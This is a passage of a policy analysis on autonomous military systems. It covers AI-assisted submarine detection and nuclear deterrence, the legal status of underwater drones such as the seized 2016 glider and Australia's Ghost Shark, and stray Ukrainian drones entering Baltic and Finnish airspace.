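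*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. It calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *China’s Undersea Strategy* (2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Horowitz doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult. He says China's planned network of sensors from the seabed to space is still in development.

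For the open ocean over the next ten years or so, these replies seem stronger than Stupples's case, but they are less convincing for the long run. Stefanick's article came out in February 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Submarines also change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class boat began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science in general, someone could discover a new way to detect submarines and deploy it faster than a navy could rebuild its fleet.

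### One submarine or the whole fleet

Finding one missile submarine for an afternoon is useful to a navy but does not remove the adversary's ability to retaliate. To do that, the navy would have to know where all of the adversary's missile submarines at sea were at the same moment and be ready to sink them all.

Stefanick calculates how long a search would take under conditions that favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each. Ten American attack submarines, two to an area, know the boundaries and detect anything within 10 km without fail or false alarm. They move at 10 km an hour, and nobody interferes with them. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. But they move, sometimes into water the hunters have already checked, so even after 180 days the chance of having found any given target is about 95 percent. The chance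 of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent (0.95⁵) after 180 days.

Even this assumes that a submarine, once found, is never lost, but the hunters would have to keep following the first one while they looked for the fifth. If they knew each submarine's position 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would know all five positions at once only 59 percent of the time. The other 41 percent of the time, an attack would leave at least one submarine able to fire.

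Underwater drones could take turns following a submarine, but each would need another nearby to take over. Stefanick estimates that if the drones had a communication range of 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them on station, plus many more in transit or under repair.

Following a submarine from the moment it leaves port is easier than searching for it at sea. The US Navy followed Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War, and one admiral recalled that it could do a "body count" of them. The Navy could follow them because its own submarines were much quieter, an advantage Stefanick thinks it is very unlikely to regain over Russia or China.

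Britain and France have four missile submarines each and may have only one at sea at a given time. That submarine has to leave from a known port, so small fleets like these depend much more on protecting its departure than on the arithmetic above.

### What fear of detection could lead to

Some of the fear already exists. Martinson, who studies the Chinese navy, quotes Chinese officers who call American undersea surveillance "strategic pressure". Three reactions to it seem possible in a crisis or in the years before one.

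**A government could send its submarines to sea.** This is the most likely reaction, because a submarine in port is easy to hit. Stefanick expects China to do it in an intense crisis. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), a study of a Russian weapon, notes that sending out submarines can serve as a warning but can also look to an adversary like preparation for an attack. It would also take many submarines past any foreign vessels waiting outside the ports. But the submarines can be called back, and their government may be calmer once they reach deep water.

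**A government that feared losing its submarines could order an early launch**, or give captains permission to fire if they lost contact with home. Most of the evidence for this comes from other parts of the nuclear forces. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how fear of losing the ability to retaliate leads countries to consider automated systems such as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to help ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed its command. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness over a NATO exercise. Software that wrongly reported that a rival was following all of a country's submarines could cause a similar scare.

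Soviet leaders did not launch during the war scare of 1983. A government that also has missiles on land would have little reason to launch first because it suspected its submarines were being tracked. The United States and China have both affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though a frightened person could also launch too early. The more likely danger is that, in a conventional war, one navy hunting the other's attack submarines sinks a missile submarine by mistake. The other government would then have to guess whether a campaign against its nuclear weapons had begun.

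**A government could build more weapons.** This would happen slowly, and China may already be doing it. RUSI gives two possible reasons for the growth in China's arsenal. China may be hedging against the American ability to destroy its nuclear weapons, or it may be moving towards using nuclear threats for leverage. RUSI also suggests that China's undersea sensors and growing arsenal could both be meant to protect its second strike. Fear for its submarines is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much of the growth it explains.

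### Sanctuaries and limits on trailing

A submarine sanctuary is an area of sea where one country keeps its missile submarines and others agree not to hunt them. Arms control experts have discussed the idea since the Cold War. A limit on trailing would restrict how navies follow missile submarines anywhere at sea. Either measure could reduce the risk of sinking a missile submarine by accident and would ease the pressure to fire missiles early.

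Some American officers would object to both. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence captain, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Sinking it could save cities if deterrence failed, and on this view a sanctuary would protect weapons aimed at Americans.

Even if both governments wanted the agreement, compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count the missile tubes on a submarine in port, but neither can show that no foreign submarine has entered a sanctuary. If China detected an American submarine inside one, it could prove the violation only by releasing its recordings. These would reveal where its sensors were and how well they worked, and the United States would learn which of its submarines to make quieter. If China failed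 to detect the submarine, it could not object. Attack submarines that hunt missile submarines also protect aircraft carriers, so a submarine's presence near a boundary would prove little about its purpose.

A sanctuary also narrows the area that a cheating state has to search. In the sonar example, a hunter with the improved software needed 80,000 sensors to cover one million square kilometres and would need 800,000 to cover ten million. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so confining them to a sanctuary would make them less safe. China and Russia already keep their submarines close to home, so they would lose much less.

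A narrower rule, in which governments agree not to trail missile submarines with crewless surface ships, might work better. Satellites and coastal radar can detect such ships, and a submarine's crew would hear the sonar pulses of one that followed openly, so the submarine's own country could collect much of the evidence. The rule would not cover quiet attack submarines, which are the more serious threat. The Strategist's *AI is changing Indo-Pacific naval operations* (2025) proposes that countries announce deployments of autonomous vessels in advance and test AI systems together. Announcements are realistic for surface ships, but a navy would be unlikely to announce the route of an underwater drone whose value depends on secrecy.

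The United States could also limit its operations against China's missile submarines without an agreement. Stefanick quotes a study of those submarines that suggests doing this to reduce the risk of nuclear use, though the United States would lose some advantage in a conventional war. Unlike a treaty, this would need no verification, but China would have little reason to trust it in a crisis.

### Missile submarines and the four tests

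A nuclear war that began with a mistaken fear about submarines could harm every country, not just the two whose navies were involved. Much of the search also takes place where foreign submarines are allowed to sail, either on the high seas or in the parts of Chinese and Russian bastions that are economic zones rather than territorial waters.

A country can still protect its submarines without other countries' consent by building quieter ones, deploying decoys and checking whether anyone is following a boat as it leaves port. Stefanick's analysis suggests these measures will work for at least the next 20 years. But a navy that stops hunting its rival's submarines gives up an advantage, so it would want the rival to stop too. This is a stronger reason for an agreement than any that applies to Sea Hunter's collisions or border crossings. However, the two sides would gain unequally. American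 submarines are already very hard to find, so the United States would mainly gain a less frightened opponent. The Center for Maritime Strategy similarly expects the American wish to expose rivals' fleets while protecting its own to complicate talks among several countries.

The software is already spreading, and anyone can download the *UniqueShip* recordings and code. But recordings of missile submarines remain secret, and few countries can afford enough sensors to cover an ocean. Smaller navies will probably use these tools first in straits and near ports, where a few dozen sensors might be enough.

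## Underwater drones in other countries' waters

Sonar's range depends partly on the temperature and saltiness of the water, so navies measure both wherever they expect to hunt or hide submarines. On 15 December 2016, an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was retrieving two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of the drones, according to Cronk, in *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*.

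The drone was an ocean glider, which sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy and uses its wings to turn that movement into forward motion. Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (2016) describes it as an unclassified system for recording salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. The Bowditch's crew radioed several times to demand its return. According to 6abc's *US Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese*, the only answer was "we are returning to normal operations".

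The Chinese defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to keep it from endangering passing ships. This is hard to believe. An American official quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) said the glider carried clear markings in English, and its owners were nearby and asking for it. When a reporter asked whether the drone had been spying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained about American "close-in reconnaissance" and suggested the reporter ask the US military.

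China returned the glider on 19 December, near where it had seized it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) calls the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning no other state may board or seize it, and says it had just finished a pre-programmed survey route. Furgolle's *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, says the seizure probably helped China develop its own drones. But many navies already used such gliders, so the data on board may have interested China more than the hardware.

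### Ghost Shark

Unlike the glider, which carried only sensors, Ghost Shark can carry weapons. The American company Anduril developed it with Australian government scientists. Australia committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of them in September 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). RNZ (2025) reported that ministers promised dozens, able to gather intelligence and strike "at extremely long distances from the Australian continent".

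In October 2026 the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said Ghost Sharks were reaching the navy at an increasing rate (Luck, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*). He also announced three payloads: up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and aerial drones that can scout or attack. He added that any shipping container on an Australian wharf might now have a Ghost Shark inside (eNCA, 2026, *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'*). *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video showing a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. Officials have said much less about how they will use the Ghost Shark (Arthur, 2026, *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*).

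Furgolle describes full autonomy for underwater drones in military operations as still "embryonic". Current models can avoid obstacles, adjust their routes and classify some objects by sonar, but they remain largely pre-programmed and recognize objects less well than machines on land or in the air. Most run on batteries and cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save power. Furgolle also notes that many of the largest vehicles are still demonstrators or in early tests. Ghost Shark is already in production, but neither Anduril nor the Australian navy has published evidence of how well it makes decisions on a long mission.

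### Out of reach

Sea Hunter could stop at a boundary and ask an officer for permission to cross. A submerged vehicle can't easily do that, because salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave passing through it sets off small electric currents, which use up the wave's energy. The wave's strength falls to about 37 percent over a distance, in metres, of

δ = 503 / √(σf)

where σ is the water's conductivity (about 4 siemens per metre for seawater) and *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz, which is very low for radio, the distance is 2.5 metres, and less than 1 percent of the signal's strength is left at 12.5 metres. GPS uses a frequency more than 100,000 times higher, and its signals disappear within a few centimetres of the surface.

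Lower frequencies reach deeper, but Furgolle points out that they need antennas several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long. A navy can build such an antenna on land to send orders to its submarines, but a drone can't carry one to reply.

Sound travels well under water but carries little information. At an assumed rate of 1,000 bits a second over 10 km, a 100-character message takes less than a second to send and about seven seconds to arrive, while a one-megabyte sonar image takes two hours and 13 minutes to send. Real links vary a lot with distance and noise. At this rate, a drone could quickly report a possible submarine, but an officer would wait more than two hours to see the image.

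To communicate over longer distances, the drone needs a chain of relays in the water, or it has to raise a mast or release a buoy. A navy is unlikely to have relays off another country's coast.

### How a drone can drift across a boundary

Between GPS fixes, a submerged vehicle estimates its position from its last known one. An inertial navigation system tracks the vehicle's movement by adding up measured accelerations and turns, so small measurement errors accumulate. A Doppler sonar can limit this error by bouncing sound off the seabed to measure the vehicle's speed over the ground. In deep water the sound may not reach the bottom, and the sonar can then measure speed only relative to the surrounding water. If a current is carrying both the water and the vehicle, the vehicle can't directly measure that drift.

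Suppose a drone travels at 5 knots parallel to a coast, 17 nautical miles out, which is 5 miles outside the 12-mile territorial sea. An unmeasured current pushes it towards the shore at 0.25 knots, and a one-degree heading error in the same direction adds 5 × sin 1°, or about 0.09 knots. At a combined drift of 0.34 knots, the drone enters the territorial sea after about 15 hours, while its instruments still show it 17 miles from land.

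If the drone could measure its speed against the seabed, only the heading error would remain, and the crossing would take about 57 hours. The planners could also order more frequent position fixes. A margin of about 2 miles would be enough with a fix every six hours, compared with about 8 miles with one fix a day. However, each fix requires raising a mast that someone might see, so the vehicles that try hardest to stay hidden are the most likely to stray.

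Some drones can also find their position by comparing the seabed below them with a stored map. Furgolle explains that such maps take a long time to make and that states don't necessarily share them, because they are sensitive military data. A navy's drones are therefore likely to navigate worst off the coast of a country that regards the navy as a threat, unless the navy surveys those waters first. But sending ships and gliders to do the survey can set off an incident like the one in 2016.

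It would be hard to show afterwards that a drone had entered another country's waters by accident. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base, and its captain blamed faulty navigation equipment. Swedish officers could question him and examine his records, but many still did not believe him. Investigators who recovered a drone would have only the data on board, which the drone's owner could encrypt or set to erase itself.

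### Territorial sea, economic zone and high seas

Article 20 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" in a foreign territorial sea to travel on the surface and show their flag. This wording seems to cover drones whether or not they count as ships. The drone in the example would break the rule without its owner or anyone else knowing.

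Surfacing would not be enough to make a drone's passage lawful. Article 19 bars ships in innocent passage from gathering information against the coastal state, carrying out surveys or launching military devices. A glider that surfaced with its flag up and its sensors running would probably break this rule, and so would a Ghost Shark that launched an aerial drone. Only ships have a right of passage, so if a drone is not a ship, it has no right to be in these waters even on the surface.

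The coastal state has no reliable way to order a submerged drone to leave. It may take "necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent, but lawyers disagree about how much force that allows against another navy's vessel. It will probably be more willing to use force if it is sure nobody is aboard, but observers on the surface may find it hard to distinguish a large drone from a small crewed submarine.

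**In a foreign exclusive economic zone**, drones may travel submerged, and the state operating them and the coastal state owe each other due regard. Fletcher and colleagues interpret this to mean that military surveillance should have little or no effect on the coastal state's economic and environmental rights, and that the coastal state may not seize a drone in breach of the convention.

Surveys are more contentious. Scientists need the coastal state's consent to do research in its exclusive economic zone. The United States says that military surveys are not scientific research and need no consent, while China has long objected to them in its own zone. A drone's instruments don't help to distinguish the two kinds of survey, because oceanographers and submarine hunters both want temperature and salinity data.

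The 2016 seizure took place in such waters off the Philippines, not China, so if any country could have complained about the survey, it was the Philippines. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), a note in the American Journal of International Law, places the seizure outside the "nine-dash line" that China draws around its claims in the South China Sea. None of China's statements claimed authority over the spot. The note also cites the lawyer Julian Ku, who thought China would have a very weak argument for claiming an economic zone there from Scarborough Shoal. An international tribunal had recently ruled that the shoal is a rock, which can have a territorial sea but no economic zone.

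No coastal state has jurisdiction over the high seas. Article 96 gives ships that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes the same immunity as warships, and it also applies in exclusive economic zones. The glider's location therefore gave China no right to it, and the dispute is about what kind of object the glider was.

### Ship, equipment or device?

A glider does not fit the convention's definition of a warship well, because Article 29 requires a commander and a crew. Some lawyers think officers and sailors ashore could meet this requirement. But the Pentagon called the glider a vessel rather than a warship, and Article 96 would protect it without a crew as long as it was a ship of some kind.

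The convention doesn't define "ship". The international collision rules define a vessel as something people use, or could use, for "transportation on water". A glider spends most of its time under water and transports only its own instruments, so it may not qualify. But in a 2002 case cited by Fletcher and colleagues, a Canadian federal court decided that an uncrewed submersible could be a vessel. A study led by Daiana Seabra Venancio at UNSW, an Australian university, found that some countries treat underwater drones as ships, some treat them as vehicles, and some leave them out of their rules.

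The table shows how the answer would change the 2016 case.

| If the glider was | Its protection where China took it | Its position in a foreign territorial sea |
|---|---|---|
| a ship on government service | Complete immunity. Taking it was unlawful from the start. | It may pass, but only on the surface, under its flag and without collecting information. |
| equipment of the Bowditch | The Bowditch's own immunity, if that extends to equipment in the water nearby. | It has no right of passage, and using it could cost the Bowditch its own. |
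| a separate device | Mainly American ownership. Removing a real hazard might be lawful, but keeping it would not. | It has no right of passage, and the coastal state could probably remove it. |

China had to return the glider under all three classifications, so the choice among them mainly affects whether Chinese sailors could lawfully pick it up at all. China's claim that the glider was a hazard to shipping works only if it was a separate device. Even then the claim is weak, because the Bowditch was about to retrieve it.

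Calling a drone a ship also burdens its owner, because ships have to keep a look-out and help people in distress. The United States accepts that having no crew doesn't by itself remove the duty to help, although a glider could do little more than report its position. For Ghost Shark, whether it counts as a warship matters more, because a long-standing rule allows only warships to carry out attacks in a war at sea. Australia therefore has a reason to argue that a vehicle laying mines qualifies.

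An unmarked drone has much less protection, because a state has to admit owning it before it can claim immunity. Furgolle describes an unmarked glider, probably a Chinese military one, that Indonesian fishermen found in their nets in an incident reported in January 2021. He expects many small or expendable drones to lack clear national markings too.

### Rules for something nobody can see

A country can do much to govern its underwater drones by itself. Since 2024, France has required civilian maritime drones to carry markings, pass safety inspections and have a trained, certified operator. Furgolle expects the French navy to adopt these requirements. A navy could also register its drones privately, set a minimum distance from foreign territorial seas, and require each drone to take a GPS fix before the possible error in its estimated position exceeds that distance. In the earlier example,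 a navy whose drones took one fix a day would have to keep them out of a strip 8 miles wide, but it could watch much of that strip from outside.

Venancio proposes international registration rules for underwater drones and a classification by function and level of autonomy, modelled on the International Maritime Organization's work on crewless surface ships. This could settle who is liable for a collision. Registration identifies a drone's owner, but another country can use that information only after finding the drone, and a navy would probably refuse to put a secret vehicle on a public list.

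Two countries could also notify each other of deployments. This would reveal very little about a survey glider working beside its mother ship, but it would defeat the purpose of sending a Ghost Shark on a secret mission. Notification after something goes wrong is more realistic, since a navy that has lost a drone carrying mines near a foreign port may prefer to report it rather than have someone else find it.

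Navies already have agreements about meeting each other at sea. In 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in two days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep a safe distance while watching each other, signal their intentions, and avoid simulated attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement worked partly because it didn't limit how many ships either side had or where they sailed. However, it defined warships as having crews, and its rules depended on captains who could see or signal to each other. It said little about submerged submarines.

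The voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific countries' navies approved in 2014, sets out safe distances, radio phrases and manoeuvring signals. The United States and China had both already accepted it, but it did not prevent the Chinese ship from taking the glider. The code is designed to stop misunderstandings, and there was little to misunderstand because the Americans had explained by radio what they wanted. The Pentagon then raised the matter through the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an existing forum for talks between the two militaries. Such a forum can be useful after an incident even if the vehicle was hidden beforehand.

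Two other treaties are better models for vehicles that stay out of sight. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose, and drifting ones to become harmless within an hour after the navy loses control of them, without requiring the navy to reveal where every mine is. A similar rule could require an armed drone to disable its weapons if it can no longer determine its position. The 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts requires countries to return space objects that land on their territory if the launching state asks. A version for drones would let a navy keep a deployment secret until it wanted the drone back, when it would have to admit that the drone was its own.

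Neither rule would be easy to check in advance, because a foreign inspector would need to examine the software. A navy also has some reason to prefer a drone that destroys itself to one that surfaces, where a rival could collect it. But a navy loses little by disabling the weapons once the drone is lost, and doing so protects its own sailors during recovery.

### Underwater drones and the four tests

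A stray drone can tangle a fishing net or damage a boat in another country's waters, and one carrying mines could kill whoever finds it. The navy that launches it can prevent most of these accidents by keeping it farther from foreign waters, checking its position more often and using weapons that disable themselves. But a government's own safety rules will not stop it from ordering a deliberate attack on undersea cables or pipelines, a threat that Furgolle expects drones to increase.

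Most long missions pass through exclusive economic zones and the high seas, where no country can set rules for every navy's drones. A coastal state has that authority in its territorial sea, but it may never learn that a drone is there. Estonia or Finland can at least see on radar when a stray Ukrainian aerial drone enters its airspace.

A navy loses fairly little by staying out of foreign territorial seas, so it can do this whatever its rivals do. If it gave up surveys in a rival's economic zone, it would lose the maps and sound measurements it needs to navigate and to hunt submarines, so it would want the rival to do the same. Reciprocity also matters for seizures, but there it makes agreement easier. China now has its own gliders and large underwater drones in the water, and the United States could use any right China claims to pick up American drones against Chinese ones. A shared rule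 that marked government drones are immune from seizure would protect both fleets, but it wouldn't protect a drone whose owner won't acknowledge it.

The vehicles are spreading quickly. Furgolle lists recent military projects in 18 countries, including Iran and North Korea, and says a simple commercial glider costs a few thousand euros. Conroy says several other countries are interested in Ghost Shark. Australia and the United States could require markings and self-disabling weapons as a condition of any sale, but they have no such leverage over buyers of ordinary gliders.

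## Ukrainian drones that entered Baltic and Finnish airspace

A country is more likely to notice a stray drone in its airspace than one under its waters, but it still misses some. On 24 August 2026, drone wreckage was found near Aakre in southern Estonia, and the authorities do not know when the drone arrived. The defence minister, Martin Herem, included it in his count of 39 Ukrainian drones that had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days since March, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six fell on Estonian territory. Herem said Ukraine used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets over the same months.

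Ukraine's long-range attack drones are small aircraft that carry a warhead along a route set before launch. In 2026 many of them flew towards Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland. Nearly 40 percent of Russia's oil and gas exports pass through its Baltic ports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).

### From March to November

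Lithuanian radar did not detect a drone that crashed in the country on 23 March, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Two days later, at 3:43 a.m., another drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in north-eastern Estonia. Estonian World's *A drone from Russian airspace strikes the chimney* reports that the drone had crossed the border only a couple of minutes earlier. It exploded but hurt nobody and did not interrupt the power supply. Officials then sent a warning meant for one region to phones across the country.

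At the end of March two drones crashed in Finland. DW (2026) reports that one still carried an unexploded warhead, which the police destroyed. Finnish jets had followed that drone but held their fire because of the risk to people and property below. In May a drone came down at an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, and the political crisis that followed brought down the Latvian government.

On 19 May, after Latvia detected a drone, a Romanian F-16 based in Lithuania shot it down over Estonia, according to AFP's *NATO jet shoots down stray Ukrainian drone in Estonia* (2026). NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance. On 14 August an Italian Typhoon, directed by controllers in Germany, shot down another drone over an unpopulated part of eastern Latvia (The Aviationist, *Italian Typhoon Shoots Down Drone Over Latvia*, 2026).

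The longest recorded flight came on the night of 10 to 11 November. Officials in Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Lithuania of unidentified objects heading its way. One drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, went briefly into Poland, then turned back and flew north across Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). Fighter jets failed to bring it down, and fragments of one of their missiles landed near the town of Biržai. Herem said that a drone entered Estonia near Krabi that night after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. If it was the same one, it had flown more than 400 km over NATO countries. All three Baltic states told some residents to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) found no reports of injuries there.

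### How a drone finds its way, and loses it

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. For each satellite *i*, it solves

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, *sᵢ* the satellite's known position, *x* the drone's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the drone's clock. A position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

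Satellite navigation signals come from about 20,000 km away and arrive extremely weak. A 10-watt jammer 20 km from the drone, with a clear line of sight, would reach it with about 40,000 times the power of a satellite signal. An ordinary receiver can't pick out the satellite signals through that much interference. Some drones carry antennas that cancel signals from the jammer's direction, which forces the jamming side to use more transmitters or more power.

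Spoofing is harder to carry out but can move a drone in a particular direction. If false signals make a drone compute a position 10 km east of its true one, the autopilot will steer west and the drone will end up 10 km west of its route. Estonia is west of Ust-Luga, so a drone whose planned route ran 8 km from the border would cross into Estonia while its instruments showed it on course.

Inertial sensors can guide the drone during a short loss of signal, but as with underwater drones, their errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error is about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

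A third method uses a camera. Software, often using a neural network, finds the drone's position by matching the ground below to stored satellite pictures, so there is no radio signal to jam. Cloud can block the view, snow changes what the ground looks like, and open water has almost nothing to match. Several of the crossings on Herem's list were over Lake Peipus or the Gulf of Narva. Many of the attacks happen at night, when the drone would need an infrared camera.

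A drone can go off course even when it calculates its position correctly. A shell fragment can bend a control surface so that the drone no longer flies where the autopilot steers it. A drone will also fly to the wrong place if someone enters the wrong coordinates before launch.

Herem listed human or equipment errors in routing and Russian electronic or physical air defences as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for the drone near Krabi. Other officials have sounded more certain than their evidence allowed. On the day of the August shootdown, the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace* (2026) gave Russian electronic warfare as the cause, although searchers found the wreckage only that evening. Six days later, in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026), the forces called it "most likely" the cause.

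No published account so far attributes any of the crossings to a decision by AI. Some Ukrainian drones can recognise targets by themselves, but they do so at the end of a flight.

### Would cameras keep drones on course?

Visual navigation should make drones stray less when satellite signals are jammed or spoofed. It also makes a programmed boundary more useful, because the drone can estimate its position from camera images when the satellite position is false. If the two positions differ by 10 km, the drone can ignore the satellite position, and Ukraine could program it to turn back whenever the camera-based position is over Estonia.

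A navigation camera can't correct for a bent control surface, and it would make a drone with wrong coordinates follow them more accurately. Backup navigation can also keep a drone in the air when a simpler one would have crashed in Russia. If the software mistakes one stretch of forest for another, the drone may fly on for a long time in the wrong country.

Suppose that eight in every 1,000 drones stray and each spends five minutes in foreign airspace, for a total of 40 minutes. If cameras cut the number to two but each of those flew on for half an hour, the total would rise to 60 minutes. But the average stray flight would have to become more than four times as long to outweigh the benefit, which seems unlikely if the drone also ends its flight when its position sources disagree. A bigger worry may be that planners would trust the cameras and move routes closer to the border. Ukraine has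 not published what equipment the stray drones carried, so the November flight can't show whether cameras help.

### A low rate and many flights

Herem's "thousands" is too vague to give one rate, so the table shows three assumptions about how many drones flew against targets near Estonia.

| Assumed flights | Entered Estonian airspace (39) | Fell in Estonia (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.95% | 0.30% |
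| 5,000 | 0.78% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.39% | 0.06% |

The middle figure, 5,000 flights, is plausible. Russian officials reported shooting down more than 60 drones over the Leningrad region, which contains both ports, in one attack in May and 54 in another in August, according to Meduza's *NATO fighter jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (2026). At 50 drones an attack, 5,000 flights would require 100 attacks in about eight months, or about two every five days.

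If each drone strayed independently with a probability of 0.78 percent, the chance of at least one crossing in an attack by 50 drones would be 1 − 0.9922⁵⁰, or about 32 percent. Halving the rate would still leave about 20 crossings over the period. Ukraine would need a rate below 0.02 percent to expect fewer than one crossing.

If the drones had strayed independently, their crossings would likely also have fallen on about 32 different days. Herem counted crossings on only 12 days, with an average of more than three drones on each. The drones probably strayed in groups because they shared a cause, such as one jammer or one badly planned route, but the clustering is not enough to tell which.

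Distance from the border also matters. On 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border, one of which entered its airspace (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). One night is weak evidence, but roughly one in twelve is about ten times the middle rate in the table. All these rates may be too low, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

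### No right of passage in the air

Foreign ships may pass through a country's territorial sea, but foreign aircraft need permission to fly over it. Article 3 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation forbids military and other state aircraft to fly over another country without its authorisation. Under Article 89, the Convention does not limit the freedom of action of states affected by war, but customary law contains the same ban. Newsday (2026) reports that Estonia's foreign minister said his country had not given Ukraine permission to use its airspace for attacks on Russia. Ukraine's right to defend itself against Russia does not remove the need for that permission.

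The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Ukraine's armed forces launched the drones, so the conduct is easy to attribute to Ukraine, and a breach of airspace generally does not depend on intent.

Ukraine's best defence is force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. The commission's commentary mentions aircraft forced into foreign airspace by damage, loss of control or a storm. But the excuse fails if the state assumed the risk. The defence was much stronger in March than in November, because by then Ukraine knew that drones on these routes sometimes strayed. Even if the defence succeeds, Ukraine may still owe compensation. Ukraine has apologised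 to Estonia and Finland, and a formal apology is a recognised form of reparation.

### When one country launches and another diverts

Russia's responsibility depends on whether it only jammed signals or deliberately steered the drones. If it jammed signals to protect a port and a drone went off course, it did not choose where the drone went, though it may have known that its jamming endangered neighbours. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights. Lawyers could try to extend this duty to jamming. If Russia deliberately steered a drone into Estonia, its responsibility would be much clearer, because it would have used the drone as its own. Ukraine could still be responsible for sending the drone along a risky route.

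The evidence is split among three countries. Ukraine has the planned route, Russia has the records of its transmissions, and the country where the drone ends up has a radar track and perhaps some wreckage. A memory chip recovered from the wreckage might show the satellite position jumping 10 km while the inertial sensors recorded no such movement. That would be good evidence of spoofing, but it would not show whether Russia meant to send the drone into Estonia or only to keep it away from the port.

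Ukraine told Reuters it had intelligence that Russia had deliberately redirected the drones. An adviser to Lithuania's president said such redirection was possible. A senior Swedish military source accused Ukraine of deliberately flying drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Both accusations could be true, since a small change of course can take a drone across a nearby border.

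Baltic governments support Ukraine, which gives them a reason to accept its account. Herem pointed to the small share of drones that strayed, and said the surviving parts gave no evidence of deliberate routes through Estonia. This is a fairly strong argument against planned shortcuts through Estonian airspace, but a weaker one against routes that ran too close to it.

### What each side can do

Ukraine can do the most on its own to prevent these incursions. It can double-check routes, give its drones an independent source of position data and keep them "as far from the NATO territory as possible", as Estonia's then defence minister asked. Longer routes may take the drones past more Russian air defences, and fewer attacks would then succeed.

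The Baltic states can detect drones earlier and send warnings to the right places. Lithuania has set aside €500 million for detecting airborne threats, especially low-flying ones. Shooting drones down is harder. Herem estimated that keeping Estonia's defences ready around the clock, all year, would take more than 1,000 people. Estonia's military commander has also ruled out firing where the effects could reach Russia. Finland has its own fighters, but as the March flight showed, letting a drone crash may be safer than shooting it down over houses.

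The Baltic states have no fighter jets of their own, so they depend on NATO's. The May shootdown needed Latvian detection, a Romanian aircraft and a base in Lithuania. The November failure shows that pooling these resources doesn't guarantee a hit. Ukraine could help by privately telling its neighbours when an attack is coming, though every extra person who knows increases the risk of a leak. Even Belarus sent Lithuania a warning, which suggests that a simple hotline can work between governments that distrust each other.

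### Stray drones and the four tests

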